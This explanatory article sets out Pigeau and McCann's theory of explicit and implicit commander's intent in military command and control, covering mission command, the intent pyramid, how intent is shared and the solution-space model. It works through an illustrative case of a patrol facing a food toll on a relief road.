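# Explicit and implicit intent in command and control

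## Commander's intent and the Canadian research programme

Commander's intent is what a military commander wants an operation to achieve and why, with all the connotations that the aim carries. It matters because subordinates often have to act when their orders no longer fit the situation, and understanding the aim is then their best guide. Commanders include a short statement of their intent in their orders. In the 1990s two defence scientists in Toronto, Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, developed a theory that divides intent into an explicit part, which the commander states, and an implicit part, which the commander leaves unsaid and expects subordinates to understand. They made the sharing of both parts the core of a new definition of command and control (C2), the military term for directing operations.

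### Orders and intent statements

Armies in the English-speaking world commonly write an operation order in five paragraphs. The first describes the situation, including friendly forces and what the commander knows of the enemy. The second gives the mission: who is to do what, when, where and why. The third, on execution, sets out the plan and each unit's tasks, and the last two deal with supply and with command and communications. UNITAF's *SMEAC*, a handbook page from a gaming community that copies the military format, places the commander's intent in the execution paragraph, before the scheme of manoeuvre.

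An intent statement is short by design. A passage of doctrine that Armchair General, a military-history magazine, reprints gives its typical length as three to five sentences and expects the commander to write it personally. It should be easy to remember, and people two echelons down should understand it clearly, so that a company commander knows what the brigade wants as well as what the battalion wants. The Canadian Army's 1996 manual *Command* makes the same demand from below: subordinates must understand the intent of their immediate superior and of the commander two levels up. (Colonel C.J. Weicker summarises the manual in a chapter printed next to Pigeau and McCann's *Establishing Common Intent* (2006).)

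Commanders state the purpose of an operation separately from its tasks because the purpose tends to outlast them, as the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* explains. Suppose a company has the task of seizing a bridge so that a brigade can cross a river by nightfall. If the enemy blows up the bridge, the task no longer makes sense, but a company commander who knows the purpose can start looking for a ford instead of having to ask for new orders.

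Writers differ on what else the statement should include. The Marine Corps article allows for a method and a desired end state alongside the purpose. Colonel Bernd Horn, a Canadian officer who wrote the opening chapter of Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008), asks for the desired end state and the acceptable risk.

Horn also describes how a stated intent can be lost as it passes down the chain of command. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, his battalion received an order to stand by and very little else. He gave his company commanders and key staff detailed orders covering the situation as far as he knew it, the notice to move, and the probable tasks and locations. He thought he had removed the ambiguity. Months later he saw the orders one of his platoon commanders had given the section commanders. They came to three lines: no idea what was happening, be prepared to move, could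 be anywhere on security-type tasks. Only one company commander stood between Horn and that platoon. This is a single recollection, but all the intent lost in it was explicit.

### Mission command

Mission command is a command philosophy in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them to decide how. Horn writes that the commander also provides the resources and keeps control measures to a minimum. He lists the same five fundamentals as the Army's 1996 manual: unity of effort, decentralised authority, trust, mutual understanding, and timely and effective decisions.

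Detailed orders co-ordinate people by telling each of them what to do. When a commander instead lets subordinates decide for themselves, the commander depends on intent to keep their decisions consistent with one another. Horn quotes Colonel Roger Noble, who commanded the Al Muthanna Task Group in Iraq in 2005, as calling for a binding "glue".

Horn's example comes from Rwanda, where in August 1994 the Canadian commander of the United Nations mission received reports of mass killings in the south-east. Short of troops, he sent a platoon of fewer than 40 airborne soldiers with a simple directive to provide a presence that would raise the population's confidence and to find out whether the reports were true. The soldiers worked out the method themselves. They patrolled so constantly, on foot and in vehicles, that the local authorities, as the mission's commander later wrote, believed at least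 one company and perhaps two had arrived. Villagers began to come home. An infantry battalion eventually relieved the platoon. Horn credits the soldiers' clear grasp of the commander's intent. This is plausible, but the example includes no comparison, and a good platoon under detailed orders might have done as well.

He does not recommend mission command everywhere. Inexperienced juniors and some coalition contingents may lack the training for it, and an immediate crisis may call for direct orders. Stewart (2006) firmly supports the philosophy in *Mission command*, a report from the Toronto laboratory where Pigeau and McCann worked, but reports that armies practise it unevenly. The term has no single authoritative definition. One formation commander told Stewart that he had kept tight control at the start of an offensive and loosened it as events unfolded. In exercises with digital command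 systems, commanders who liked to decentralise used the equipment to transmit their intent, while those inclined to micromanage used it to micromanage. More broadly, Stewart cautions that trust, expertise and broad experience take years to build, so an army cannot adopt mission command quickly by decree.

### The programme in Toronto

According to *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), Pigeau and McCann took on the job of setting up a C2 research programme in 1993 at the Defence and Civil Institute of Environmental Medicine, a military laboratory in Toronto that later became part of Defence Research and Development Canada. They spent about a year reading books and journals, consulting other researchers, interviewing commanders from all the services, going to military conferences and sitting in on meetings of the directorates developing C2 systems. But their foreword to Stouffer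 and Farley puts the beginning in 1994.

They found that neither soldiers nor scientists agreed on what the basic words meant. Greg Foster, a defence analyst, had described C2 theory in 1988 as "inchoate" and "seemingly random", and after their year of study they thought he was right. The official definitions did not help because they were circular. NATO defined command as an individual's authority for the "direction, co-ordination, and control of military forces", so the meaning of command depended on the meaning of control. The definition of control in turn borrowed its concepts from the definition of command, and the definition of C2 was, on their reading, a longer restatement of the one for control.

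The 2008 foreword emphasises a different finding. Its writers recall that research on C2 was almost entirely about better information and communication systems. The commanders they met thought well of such systems but ranked them rather low among the causes of a successful mission. Leadership, handling stress, taking responsibility, building trust and delegating authority mattered more to them, and they considered it indispensable to formulate and articulate intent correctly. This testimony is valuable, but it is loose evidence because neither account gives the number of interviews or the questions, and the foreword was written from memory some fourteen years later, when its writers had long since made intent the centre of their theory.

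### Control and command

Pigeau and McCann, who describe themselves as exasperated, started again from scratch, beginning with control. Engineers use the word for feedback, as when a thermostat compares a room's temperature with a set temperature and acts to reduce the difference. Pigeau and McCann include such devices in military control, along with the chain of command, standard procedures, rules of engagement, military law, doctrine, plans and equipment. They sort all of this into structures, which mark out a problem and make it manageable (an order of battle, a terrain database), and processes, the regulated procedures through which structures do work. They define control as "those structures and processes devised by command to enable it and to manage risk". Control brings speed and order but reduces flexibility, since any structure a force adopts rules out others that might have suited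 the problem better.

Pigeau and McCann assign much to control but reserve creativity and will for command. People need creativity to invent procedures and to change them when they no longer fit events. Will, defined as "diligent purposefulness", needs both motivation and opportunity. Pigeau and McCann illustrate motivation with the work-to-rule, a form of industrial action in which staff do exactly what the written rules require. This slows production because every workplace relies on people solving small problems that no rule covers. They therefore define command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission".

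The definition will seem odd to anyone used to thinking of command as giving orders. A platoon commander who relays the company commander's order to a sergeant unchanged is controlling, while one who first interprets the order and adapts it to local conditions is commanding. Deciding when to open fire is command, and correcting the aim between shots at the same target is control. If one soldier tells another exactly when to shoot and when to stop, the first is commanding and the second is controlling.

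### Who can command

The whole scheme rests on Pigeau and McCann's assumption that "only humans command". They argue that only humans show the range of flexible thinking that unexpected operational problems demand, accept responsibility for success or failure, and have the drive to lift a merely satisfactory performance to an outstanding one. Since their definition of command contains the words "human will", the assumption is true by definition, and no machine, however capable, could be evidence against it. The three supporting reasons are more open to argument. The claim about flexible thinking is an empirical one about what machines can do, and it could become false. The claim about responsibility is stronger because it concerns who can answer for an act.

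They build on this with a model of command capability in three dimensions: competency, authority and responsibility. A person should have the three in balance. Authority without a willingness to accept responsibility leads to "dangerous command". Responsibility without authority makes command ineffectual, and their example is General Roméo Dallaire, who led the United Nations force in Rwanda with a deep sense of obligation and too little power to act. They argue that automated weapons risk both conditions at once, because the system receives authority that it cannot take responsibility for, while the human commander remains responsible for actions over which he or she has less authority than before.

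The definition excludes machines but does not restrict command to commanders. Any member of the force can command by creatively expressing his or her will in the service of the mission. A fighter pilot alone in the cockpit or a soldier cut off from the group can do so with nobody to give orders to. Pigeau and McCann's *Redefining Command and Control* (2000) opens with several quotations, including one about a private named Haggard at Dieppe in 1942. No non-commissioned officer was leading, so Haggard took charge and, with the help of a Bren gunner, organised an attack on a position that turned out to hold about fifty enemy soldiers and four machine guns.

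The post of commander remains important in this account, but as part of control. By appointing commanders, a force gives selected people the authority to be creative and holds them accountable for the result. One can object that this stretches the word "command" far beyond its ordinary meaning. In law and doctrine, command is an authority that some people have and others lack, and Haggard had none. In 2008 Horn still used the NATO definition, which Canada had adopted, in a book for which Pigeau and McCann wrote the foreword. In *The Right Tool for the Job?*, Major Alex Day, a student at the Canadian Forces College, found Canadian C2 doctrine disjointed and urged the forces to rebuild it on the new framework, which suggests that they had not yet done so.

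### Command and control as common intent

If every soldier can command, giving everyone creative freedom may lead to chaos, but supervising everyone stifles creativity. Pigeau and McCann illustrate the danger of too much supervision with a scene from the historian Martin van Creveld's account of Vietnam, in which a company commander in a firefight has the battalion commander circling overhead in a helicopter, the brigade commander about a thousand feet above that, and the division commander higher still.

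In response to this difficulty, Pigeau and McCann define C2 as "the establishment of common intent to achieve co-ordinated action". Common intent is the overlap between what the commander intends and what the subordinates intend. They explain co-ordinated action as the arrangement of resources and effort in time and space so that the intended effects work together. The definition contains neither "command" nor "control". In their 2002 article, they remark that C2 has come to mean something different from command and control taken together, but they leave the new definition for another occasion, though they had first published it six years earlier. Their definitions also avoid the circularity they had complained of, because control depends on command for its meaning but command does not depend on control.

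### The main texts

The theory grew over more than a decade, and its parts appeared in different places.

- 1995: *Putting "Command" back into Command and Control*, a conference paper given in Ottawa. Pigeau and McCann argue that researchers have neglected the human side of C2, and they describe control as structure and process.
- 1996: *Taking Command of C2*, a symposium paper, in which they criticise the NATO definitions at length and offer the definition of C2 as common intent.
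- 1999: *Clarifying the Concepts of Control and of Command*, a paper given at Newport, Rhode Island, with the definitions of the two separate terms and the model of competency, authority and responsibility.
- 2000: *Redefining Command and Control*, a book chapter in which they apply the new definition to organisations and leadership and propose ways in which people come to share intent.
- 2002: *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control*, the article in the *Canadian Military Journal* that gives the fullest statement of command and control as separate ideas.
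- 2006: *Establishing Common Intent*, a book chapter on how explicit and implicit intent combine to keep subordinates' choices within acceptable bounds.
- 2008: *Command Intent*, a volume by researchers from several allied countries, with the foreword by Pigeau and McCann.

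## What explicit and implicit intent are

Pigeau and McCann define C2 as the establishment of common intent. In *Redefining Command and Control* they called intent the "general connotation of a specific aim or purpose", which leaves unclear whether intent includes the aim itself. In *Establishing Common Intent*, their chapter in *The Operational Art* (2006), they clarified that it does by defining intent as an aim or purpose together with all its connotations.

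Someone has to grasp the connotations to pursue the aim sensibly when events take an unexpected turn. Pigeau and McCann begin the 2006 chapter with what they call societal intent, which lies above the level of any commander. Democracies control their armed forces with laws, edicts and regulations, but they also expect the forces to follow the spirit of these rules, and to judge in an ambiguous situation what kind of response society would want and how strong it should be. Even the most junior member of a force has intent, including goals and opinions about the mission, and the commander's task is to focus these with his or her own intent.

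### The two parts and their overlap

Explicit intent is the part of intent that the commander communicates publicly, including the stated objective and every elaboration of it. It covers the intent statement in a written order, but also the rest of the order, the briefing, and the questions subordinates ask and the answers they get. Pigeau and McCann also count figures and non-verbal expressions among the means of sharing it.

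Implicit intent is what the commander leaves unexpressed, "for reasons of expediency", but assumes that subordinates understand. Day's detailed student paper on the 2000 chapter gives some examples: how much risk the commander is willing to take, how to treat possible damage to the environment, and what might follow if the press found out about the operation. According to Pigeau and McCann, a commander uses explicit intent to direct subordinates, while implicit intent guides or bounds what they do in circumstances that nobody anticipated, without directing them to any particular action.

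The overlap that makes up common intent has to cover both parts. In the 2006 chapter, Pigeau and McCann describe common intent as an ideal in which everyone shares a single objective and clearly understands how to attain it. They doubt that any unit could reach this ideal, because its members would have to be clones of the commander, and they do not think a unit should try. A unit of clones would co-ordinate its actions very well, but the actions might still be the wrong ones, and its members would be prone to groupthink, the habit of giving up the search for alternatives to preserve agreement.

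Other writers at the Toronto laboratory describe common intent as a sum. Stewart defines it as explicit intent plus whatever implicit intent is relevant to the operation. David Bryant, Ann-Renée Blais and Joseph Baranski, in a chapter of Stouffer and Farley's book, define it as the total of the communication, knowledge, ideas and beliefs that people working on an operation share. These definitions differ from Pigeau and McCann's mostly in wording, since the sum counts what lies inside the overlap. But describing common intent as a sum suggests that one could measure it by adding up items, which Pigeau and McCann's definition does not imply.

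### The intent pyramid

In the 2000 chapter, Pigeau and McCann drew intent as a pyramid with explicit intent at its tip and three layers of implicit expectation beneath. Day compares it to an iceberg.

Explicit intent consists of orders, questions and answers. Subordinates learn it by listening, reading and asking, which takes minutes or hours, and a commander can replace it just as quickly.

The layer below it is personal expectations, which Pigeau and McCann label "style and experience". Bryant and colleagues describe it as the knowledge, beliefs and mental models that a person has built up from their own experience. (A mental model is a simplified inner picture of how something works, good enough to predict what it will do next.) For example, an officer who has lost a vehicle to a roadside bomb will read an order to use a certain road differently from one who has not.

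The next layer, military expectations, is broader because people who have never met can share them. It contains training, doctrine, tradition and ethos, and so the general view of how a force ought to carry out operations. Members acquire it in schools, on exercises and in their units. Pigeau and McCann wrote in 2006 that members learn the principles of proper military conduct over a whole career, especially as they gain authority, usually through "organizational indoctrination".

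The base layer is cultural expectations, meaning the society's values, its norms, and national pride. Bryant and colleagues add beliefs about the national interest and about right and wrong. Recruits have already acquired most of this layer by growing up in their society, so the armed forces have less influence over it than over any layer above it.

The area of each layer represents its importance. Pigeau and McCann make the layer that everyone can see the least influential of the four because each layer rests on the one below and is shaped by it. The words in an order mean something only to a reader who brings expectations to them, and those expectations determine which of several meanings the reader takes. Bryant and colleagues connect this with research on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that two speakers know they share. Speakers leave out most of a message and rely on the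 listener to supply it. Many experiments support this account of conversation, but Bryant and colleagues note that few researchers have tested it in large organisations under natural conditions.

This reason holds for interpretation, but it does not show that explicit intent has little influence on what a force does. The same platoon, with the same culture, training and experience, will defend a bridge on Monday and demolish it on Tuesday if the order changes. Its deeper expectations affect how it does both jobs, and the order decides which one it does. The explicit layer is therefore "least influential" only in the sense that it contributes the smallest share of what people need to understand an aim. The drawing is a conjecture even about these shares, since, as Bryant and colleagues point out, nobody has shown that influence grows from layer to layer in such an orderly way.

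The pyramid also shows where a person's expectations can conflict. In Day's account, Pigeau and McCann hold that people feel stress when one layer conflicts with another, and that the stress lasts until some of the expectations change. The lowest ones are the hardest to change. For example, a soldier may have orders to turn hungry people away from a food store. The commander can withdraw the order in a moment, but a soldier who grew up believing that the hungry should be fed will not give up that belief just because a superior has explained the reasons for the order.

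### How people come to share intent

A pyramid describes one person, but co-ordination needs at least two, so Pigeau and McCann adapted the work of Ikujiro Nonaka to explain how intent passes between people. Nonaka, a Japanese theorist of organisations, described in 1994 how organisations create knowledge by converting it between tacit and explicit forms. One person's intent can start as explicit or implicit, and another person can end up with either kind, which makes four combinations. Pigeau and McCann name a mechanism for each.

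Dialogue turns one person's explicit intent into another's explicit intent. It requires a common language, a minimum of competence in it, and a medium that can carry the exchange. It also has to run in both directions, because the commander learns whether subordinates have understood only when they ask or answer questions. Horn's orders of 2001, which one platoon commander reduced to three lines, are an example of what happens without two-way dialogue.

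Socialisation passes implicit intent from person to person without anyone making it explicit. People spend time together, watch what others do and infer what they value. This works in both directions, but slowly, because each person has to observe the other many times. People who matter in the group, such as peers, supervisors and commanders, have the most effect, especially if their conduct is consistent. *Redefining Command and Control* opens with several quotations, including one from General Matthew Ridgway, who held that it helped his soldiers' spirits to see the "Old Man" up there in the snow and mud, as cold and miserable as they were. He was talking about morale, but soldiers who see their general at the front also learn something about what he will expect of other officers.

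Internalisation runs one way, from one person's explicit intent to another's implicit intent. Someone hears or reads a direction often enough that it becomes an expectation, perhaps without their noticing. Whether this happens depends on what the person sees at the same time. If a commander urges care for civilians and then laughs at a story about a smashed market stall, Pigeau and McCann's account implies that the laugh may undo the instruction.

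Externalisation is the attempt to make one's own implicit intent explicit, often to pass it on through dialogue. This is difficult because the values and concepts involved cannot be put directly into words. People instead use metaphors and parables, which let listeners explore an unfamiliar idea through a familiar one. War stories told in a mess presumably serve this purpose, among others.

According to Day's summary, people share explicit intent intermittently, through dialogue and externalisation, while the other two mechanisms, internalisation and socialisation, go on almost all the time. Sharing explicit intent requires a language that conveys a lot of information efficiently. Sharing implicit intent requires frequent, prolonged contact and a rich store of experience. A commander can therefore improve explicit intent on the eve of an operation but must have started building implicit intent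 long before, while the force was training.

Bryant and colleagues describe the mechanisms a little differently. They treat socialisation, externalisation and internalisation as ways in which people acquire implicit intent without conscious effort. That description fits socialisation well enough, but it hardly fits a commander searching for the right metaphor, where Day's version is more convincing.

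By 2006 Pigeau and McCann considered dialogue and socialisation the most important of the four. They also thought these were necessary but not sufficient for common intent, because subordinates who share all the relevant knowledge must still be able to reason from it and be willing to make the effort.

### An order to secure a relief area

In *Establishing Common Intent*, Pigeau and McCann give the example of a force whose objective is to secure and stabilise an area so that humanitarian relief can go ahead. They ask how explicit the commander's instructions should be, how far the commander should elaborate on them, and when elaboration must give way to action. They don't supply an order or an incident, so everything in the following case beyond that objective is illustrative.

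Suppose that a battalion commander gives a company these instructions:

- Secure the town, and the road between the town and the airfield, by noon on Friday.
- Keep both secure for thirty days so that relief agencies can distribute food and medicine.
- By the end of that time the agencies' trucks should be reaching all five distribution points every day without a military escort.

At the briefing, the company commander asks whether soldiers may ride with the trucks in the first week. The battalion commander answers that they may if the agency asks for it. This answer is part of explicit intent, just as the written lines are.

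The battalion commander also has much in mind that is in neither the order nor the answer. The layers of the pyramid are a way to sort it.

| Layer | What it adds to the order | How the company could have learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Talk to the town's elders before searching any house. Report trouble early, even if it might go away. | Exercises under this commander, and stories about earlier missions |
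| Military | "Secure" means being ready to hold the ground against an attack, beyond merely occupying it. Keep a reserve. Use force only as the rules of engagement allow. | Training, doctrine and unit routine |
| Cultural | Relief is for those who need it, whichever side they support. Soldiers do not take a share. | Upbringing, reinforced by military education |

On the tenth day, armed men stop a truck on the airfield road. They tell the patrol behind it that they will let it through in return for a tenth of the food. The lieutenant leading the patrol cannot reach her superiors by radio. Nobody mentioned tolls in the order or at the briefing, and paying would satisfy the order's wording, since the truck would still arrive, with nine-tenths of its load.

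She still refuses. Giving armed men food meant for the hungry strikes her as plainly wrong, and she doesn't need an order to know that. She knows from her training that the rules of engagement do not let her open fire on people who are only blocking a road, and that a patrol has to be able to defend itself while it waits. She also knows from exercises that the battalion commander likes to go through the elders. She keeps the truck where it is, sends a section into town to find an elder, and keeps trying the radio. Each layer helped her rule out or find an option, and together they led her to a course of action that the commander would recognise as his own intent, although he had never thought about tolls on that road.

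The commander could have added a line forbidding tolls, but he could not have added one for every such case, and the new line would itself have needed interpreting. Its reader would have had to judge whether a bottle of water for a thirsty militiaman, or a lift into town, counted as a toll. Each further instruction reduces one uncertainty but leaves the reader to judge what falls under its terms, so the answer to Pigeau and McCann's question about when to stop elaborating cannot be "when everything is clear".

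### Whose expectations?

Suppose instead that the lieutenant had previously served on a mission where every convoy paid small tolls, the food got through, and no superior objected. She now pays the tenth without hesitation, sure that she is doing what the commander wants. The definition makes it hard to say whether she has acted on implicit intent or against it.

The answer depends on which of Pigeau and McCann's descriptions one uses. In 2006 they describe implicit intent as what the commander leaves unsaid and assumes that subordinates understand. By that description, the lieutenant has gone against the commander's implicit intent. Their pyramid of 2000 instead depicts any individual's intent. Its layers are expectations that a person has absorbed, and they can conflict within that person and cause stress. Bryant and colleagues similarly define implicit intent as the internalised knowledge,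 expectations and beliefs that guide a person's actions. On this definition, the lieutenant has followed her own implicit intent.

Pigeau and McCann's 2000 and 2006 accounts overlap but differ in emphasis. In 2000 each person holds the expectations, whereas in 2006 they mainly appear as what a commander's message leaves unexpressed. Yet Day's examples from the earlier framework, such as the risk a commander will accept, are already the commander's concerns. In the 2006 chapter, Pigeau and McCann still write that commanders need to know how well subordinates have internalised the principles of proper military behaviour. They add that subordinates should find their own solutions within principles that come from the commander during exercises, from the military profession over a career, and from society's legal and ethical norms. These three sources closely match the three implicit layers, though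 the chapter does not include the drawing.

The two descriptions agree when commander and subordinate have the same expectations, as they do in most of Pigeau and McCann's examples of good command. They differ when the commander assumes something the subordinate has never learned, or the subordinate takes for granted something the commander would reject. This matters because the theory's central claim about implicit intent is that it limits what subordinates do. Only expectations that subordinates themselves hold can do this, and they help the mission only if the commander assumed the same ones.

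The term "implicit intent" is clearest when it refers only to what the commander leaves unsaid and assumes is understood. That assumption relies on the subordinate's internalised expectations. In this usage, the lieutenant who pays the toll has misread the commander's implicit intent, and the commander was also wrong to assume that she would know it.

The distinction also helps explain Stewart's metaphor of a reservoir of implicit intent, which a force builds up over years and draws on when explicit direction fails. Only members' expectations could accumulate in this way, since a commander's unsaid wishes about a particular mission come and go with that mission. Most of the reservoir is irrelevant to any one operation, and Stewart calls the unused part potential implicit intent. For example, a shared belief about how to treat prisoners becomes part of someone's aim only when a patrol takes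 prisoners.

### Unspoken and tacit

A second ambiguity is why implicit intent goes unsaid. If it is left out for expediency, the commander could have stated it. The commander in the relief area could have told the company to consult the elders first, and would have done so if anyone had asked. But Day, summarising the 2000 chapter, calls implicit intent unconscious, and the mechanism of externalisation exists because some of it is tacit knowledge, know-how that people show in action but find hard to put into words. In 2000, Pigeau and McCann cite *The Tacit Dimension* by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea famous, and several psychological studies of implicit learning, in which people pick up regularities that they cannot state. Some of that meaning seems to have carried over into "implicit intent".

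Much of the implicit intent in the pyramid is not tacit in this sense. Doctrine consists largely of manuals, and the rules of engagement are written instructions. In 2006 Pigeau and McCann wrote of tacit knowledge of the guiding principles that bound military conduct, but they said in the same chapter that the Canadian Forces have set out these principles, at their highest level, in a published manual, *Duty with Honour*. A commander leaves a principle that anyone can look up out of a particular order because there is no need to repeat it. The skill of applying the principle, of recognizing a case that it covers, may well be tacit.

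The patrol on the airfield road has to deal with both kinds of implicit intent. The rule against paying armed men to let relief through is unspoken, but it could be stated in one sentence. An experienced sergeant may be good at judging whether the men at the barrier are nervous or about to shoot, how close to stand to them, and how long to stay silent before speaking, but bad at explaining how. Writing these skills into the order would help very little.

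Bryant and colleagues liken implicit intent to tacit knowledge because both are tied to goals, concern how to do things, and are acquired with little help from the organisation. The last point fits the military layer of the pyramid less well than it fits tacit knowledge, because armies spend a great deal of money teaching that layer.

The distinction between kinds of implicit intent matters because their remedies differ. If a commander has merely left something out, a subordinate can get it by asking a good question, and the answer becomes part of explicit intent. If the commander has never noticed holding an expectation, a question may still bring it out, but somebody has to think of asking it. Questions can bring out only part of a tacit skill, and subordinates have to learn the rest by working alongside people who have it.

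## How stated and unstated intent work together

A commander cannot put a whole intent into words, so every order involves choosing how much to state and how much to leave to what subordinates already understand. Pigeau and McCann discuss this choice in their 2006 chapter in *The Operational Art*. They first ask the more general question of how a large force gets its many parts to act together, then use explicit and implicit intent to answer it.

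### Explicit control and emergent behaviour

One way to co-ordinate people is to control them explicitly, through an organisation, rules for communicating and instructions that fix what each person does. Canadian officers learn a formal planning procedure of this kind. Pigeau and McCann believe that armed forces owe a great deal to explicit control, but they call it brittle. A procedure written for one set of conditions often fails in others, because its writers had to assume that they already knew the right solution. A force with a great many procedures also teaches its members not to look for alternatives. Explicit control also requires people to maintain equipment, staff headquarters and revise manuals, and this upkeep can eventually outweigh the benefit.

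The alternative is to give little or no direction and let co-ordinated action emerge as people respond to their surroundings and to one another. Pigeau and McCann argue that order commonly appears by itself in nature. Gently heated water can organise itself into hexagonal currents called Bénard cells. Termites build nests although each one responds only to its immediate surroundings. The entomologist Grassé described this kind of co-ordination, which biologists call stigmergy, in 1959.

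The examples show that order can appear without a director, but not that it will serve a purpose somebody has chosen. Water has no mission, and although the termites' building does serve the colony, Pigeau and McCann themselves point out that evolution took hundreds of thousands or even millions of years to produce such behaviour, with an unknown number of failures along the way. An army cannot learn to co-ordinate like that in the middle of an operation.

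Pigeau and McCann therefore rely more on the human ability to think ahead, discuss a plan and agree on who does what, which insects lack. Their example is street hockey, in which players form teams and start a game without a league or a coach. The example blurs the line between explicit and implicit intent a little, because players who agree on sides and goals out loud are giving one another explicit instructions, even though none of them is in charge. It also doesn't show that the same ability would get a brigade across a river under fire. Pigeau and McCann claim only that undirected co-ordination is possible, and they accept that nothing guarantees it will happen at the right time and place.

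Explicit control is dependable in situations that planners foresaw, while emergent behaviour can adapt to unforeseen ones, though unreliably and with some waste. Every force uses both, and in Pigeau and McCann's account a commander's intent combines them. Explicit intent provides control, and implicit intent makes it more likely that subordinates' own decisions will suit the overall aim.

### The solution space

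To explain how implicit intent can do this, Pigeau and McCann start by claiming that an open-ended problem has infinitely many possible solutions. No commander has time to search them all, and subordinates who search on their own may choose solutions that clash. Yet Pigeau and McCann consider most military solutions appropriate, well co-ordinated and successful. They think this is because armed forces apply certain principles to every problem before they know what the problem is, which rules out most solutions in advance.

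They draw the solution space as a box divided along three axes: legal or illegal, professional or unprofessional, and ethical or unethical. An acceptable solution must be legal, professional and ethical, which leaves one of the eight compartments. Within each service, other limits such as physical feasibility, supply and safety can narrow the choice further.

Explicit intent identifies which of the acceptable solutions the commander has judged right, and implicit intent sets the limits of what is acceptable. If subordinates cannot reach the stated solution, or events have made it pointless, the commander expects them to look for another within those limits. In the relief operation, the battalion commander's order specified that food should reach the distribution points. A lieutenant who paid armed men a tenth of the load would still come close to that result, but she would violate the ethical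 limits.

Pigeau and McCann expect more misinterpretation when a commander's stated intent lies close to the limits of what society and the armed forces will tolerate, because a subordinate who gets it slightly wrong may exceed those limits. For example, a company that slightly misunderstands an order to keep a road open might cause a delay, but one that slightly misunderstands an order to clear the road by every means short of violence might injure someone.

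### How limits shrink the space

The eighth in the drawing is a product of three halves. If the first limit admits a share p₁ of all solutions, the next a share p₂ and so on, and if the limits are independent, the share that passes all of them is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Limits are independent when passing one doesn't change a solution's chance of passing another. Pigeau and McCann had each limit admit half of the possible solutions because that is easy to draw. They add in a note that the real region that passes every limit is probably considerably smaller, since illegal, unprofessional and unethical solutions are each likely to take up more than half of their axis.

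Suppose a staff could list 1,000 ways to secure the town and the airfield road. The table applies six independent limits in turn, in one case with each limit keeping half of the remaining options and in the other with each keeping 30 per cent. All the numbers are invented.

| Limits applied so far | Solutions left if each limit admits half | Solutions left if each limit admits 30% |
|---|---|---|
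| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Legal | 500 | 300 |
| Legal, professional | 250 | 90 |
| Legal, professional, ethical | 125 | 27 |
| The same and physical | about 63 | about 8 |
| The same and logistic | about 31 | about 2 |
| The same and safety | about 16 | fewer than 1 |

In the last column, the sixth limit leaves no options. A force can restrict its members so much that they have no acceptable course of action. Pigeau and McCann describe a related danger, warning that it is hard for an organisation to define its principles consistently enough that its members never face a legal solution they judge unethical, or a professional one that turns out to be illegal.

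The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the three principles are independent, which is unrealistic. Most illegal acts by soldiers are also unprofessional, and many are unethical. Suppose again that only 30 per cent of solutions are legal, but that four in five of the legal ones are also professional, and four in five of those are also ethical. Out of 1,000 solutions, 300 are then legal, 240 are also professional, and 192 meet all three principles. This is more than the eighth in the drawing, even though the legal limit is much stricter than a half, so strict limits alone do not make the acceptable region smaller than an eighth.

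A share of an infinite space also means little until somebody decides how to count solutions. A staff could count leaving at dawn and leaving five minutes later as one plan or two, and that choice would change the size of the region. The eighth is best read as an illustration of a more modest point. Limits that everyone in a force already accepts save a great deal of searching and make it less likely that two people searching separately will reach incompatible answers.

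Two companies can still choose plans that are lawful, professional and humane but send their vehicles down the same narrow road at the same hour. Pigeau and McCann allow for this in another drawing, where all the subordinates' intents lie inside the acceptable region, tightly clustered around the commander's in one panel and widely scattered in the other. Shared limits keep everyone out of the unacceptable region, but they are not enough to bring people's intents close together inside the acceptable one. Explicit intent is the commander's most direct means of doing that.

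### What sets the balance

For Pigeau and McCann, the commander's question is how much effort to spend on making intent explicit before trusting that subordinates understand the implicit part. Commanders interviewed by the Swedish researcher Peder Beausang reported that this effort declined after the first months of an operation. A formation commander who took over at a highly sensitive stage told Stewart that he and his staff at first supervised the units closely and occasionally intervened, then eased off once he was confident that the units were capable and understood his intent.

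Pigeau and McCann propose that a commander's estimate of the right balance between explicit and implicit intent depends on the knowledge subordinates share, their ability to reason, and their commitment to the mission.

Shared knowledge covers both the objective and the principles that limit how it is pursued. As a guide to what commanders should check, Pigeau and McCann reproduce a list of twelve kinds of knowledge that the researcher David Noble found useful to teams. It includes goals, roles and schedules, as well as how busy the others are, how far team members agree and whether the plan will still work. They reasonably call the list daunting, since a commander with several hundred subordinates could check only a small part of it.

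Reasoning ability matters because knowledge only gives subordinates a starting point. Even someone who knows all the constraints still has a vast number of possible solutions to consider, usually in a hurry. Pigeau and McCann think earlier research on teams overlooked this because of the people it studied. Work on shared mental models grew out of a programme on decision-making in the operations rooms of US warships, and work on shared situational awareness (a common grasp of what is going on) came from studies of aircrew. These were small teams of people with similar abilities, so researchers could assume that members who knew the same things would draw much the same conclusions. They can't assume this about a coalition that mixes ranks, services, nationalities and civilians.

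They advise commanders to find people who can think a problem through and put them in key posts, give harder tasks to those who can manage them, and see that subordinate commanders do the same. In informal conversations, most of the senior commanders they spoke to said they already did this.

Pigeau and McCann call the second factor "comparable" reasoning ability, which is slightly misleading. Subordinates who all reason poorly have comparable ability, but a commander would not leave them to solve a difficult problem alone. In applying the factor, Pigeau and McCann take a low value to mean that subordinates cannot draw inferences in the commander's absence, so the level of ability seems to matter at least as much as how similar it is across the group.

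### Obeying only the letter

A subordinate may know what the commander wants, be able to work out what it requires, and still not do it. Pigeau and McCann describe subordinates who pretend not to understand part of the objective and carry out its letter instead of its spirit. They compare this to work-to-rule, the industrial action they had used as an example in 2002 to explain why command needs will.

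The work-to-rule is a useful test case because the workers keep obeying. Pigeau and McCann (2002) write that the workers have lost only the motivation to use their creativity. Management keeps all its explicit control, but production falls. The fall roughly indicates how much the workplace normally depends on things that nobody has written down.

In the relief operation, a resentful platoon could do the same without breaking a rule. If the order is to secure the road between the town and the airfield, the platoon could turn back at the first house and leave the trucks to drive the last few hundred metres alone. If asked, the platoon commander could say that the order mentioned only the road. The battalion commander would then struggle to tell whether the platoon had misunderstood the order, since feigned ignorance looks much like real ignorance. Explaining the order again would help if it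 had, but otherwise the battalion commander would need to give the platoon a reason to care.

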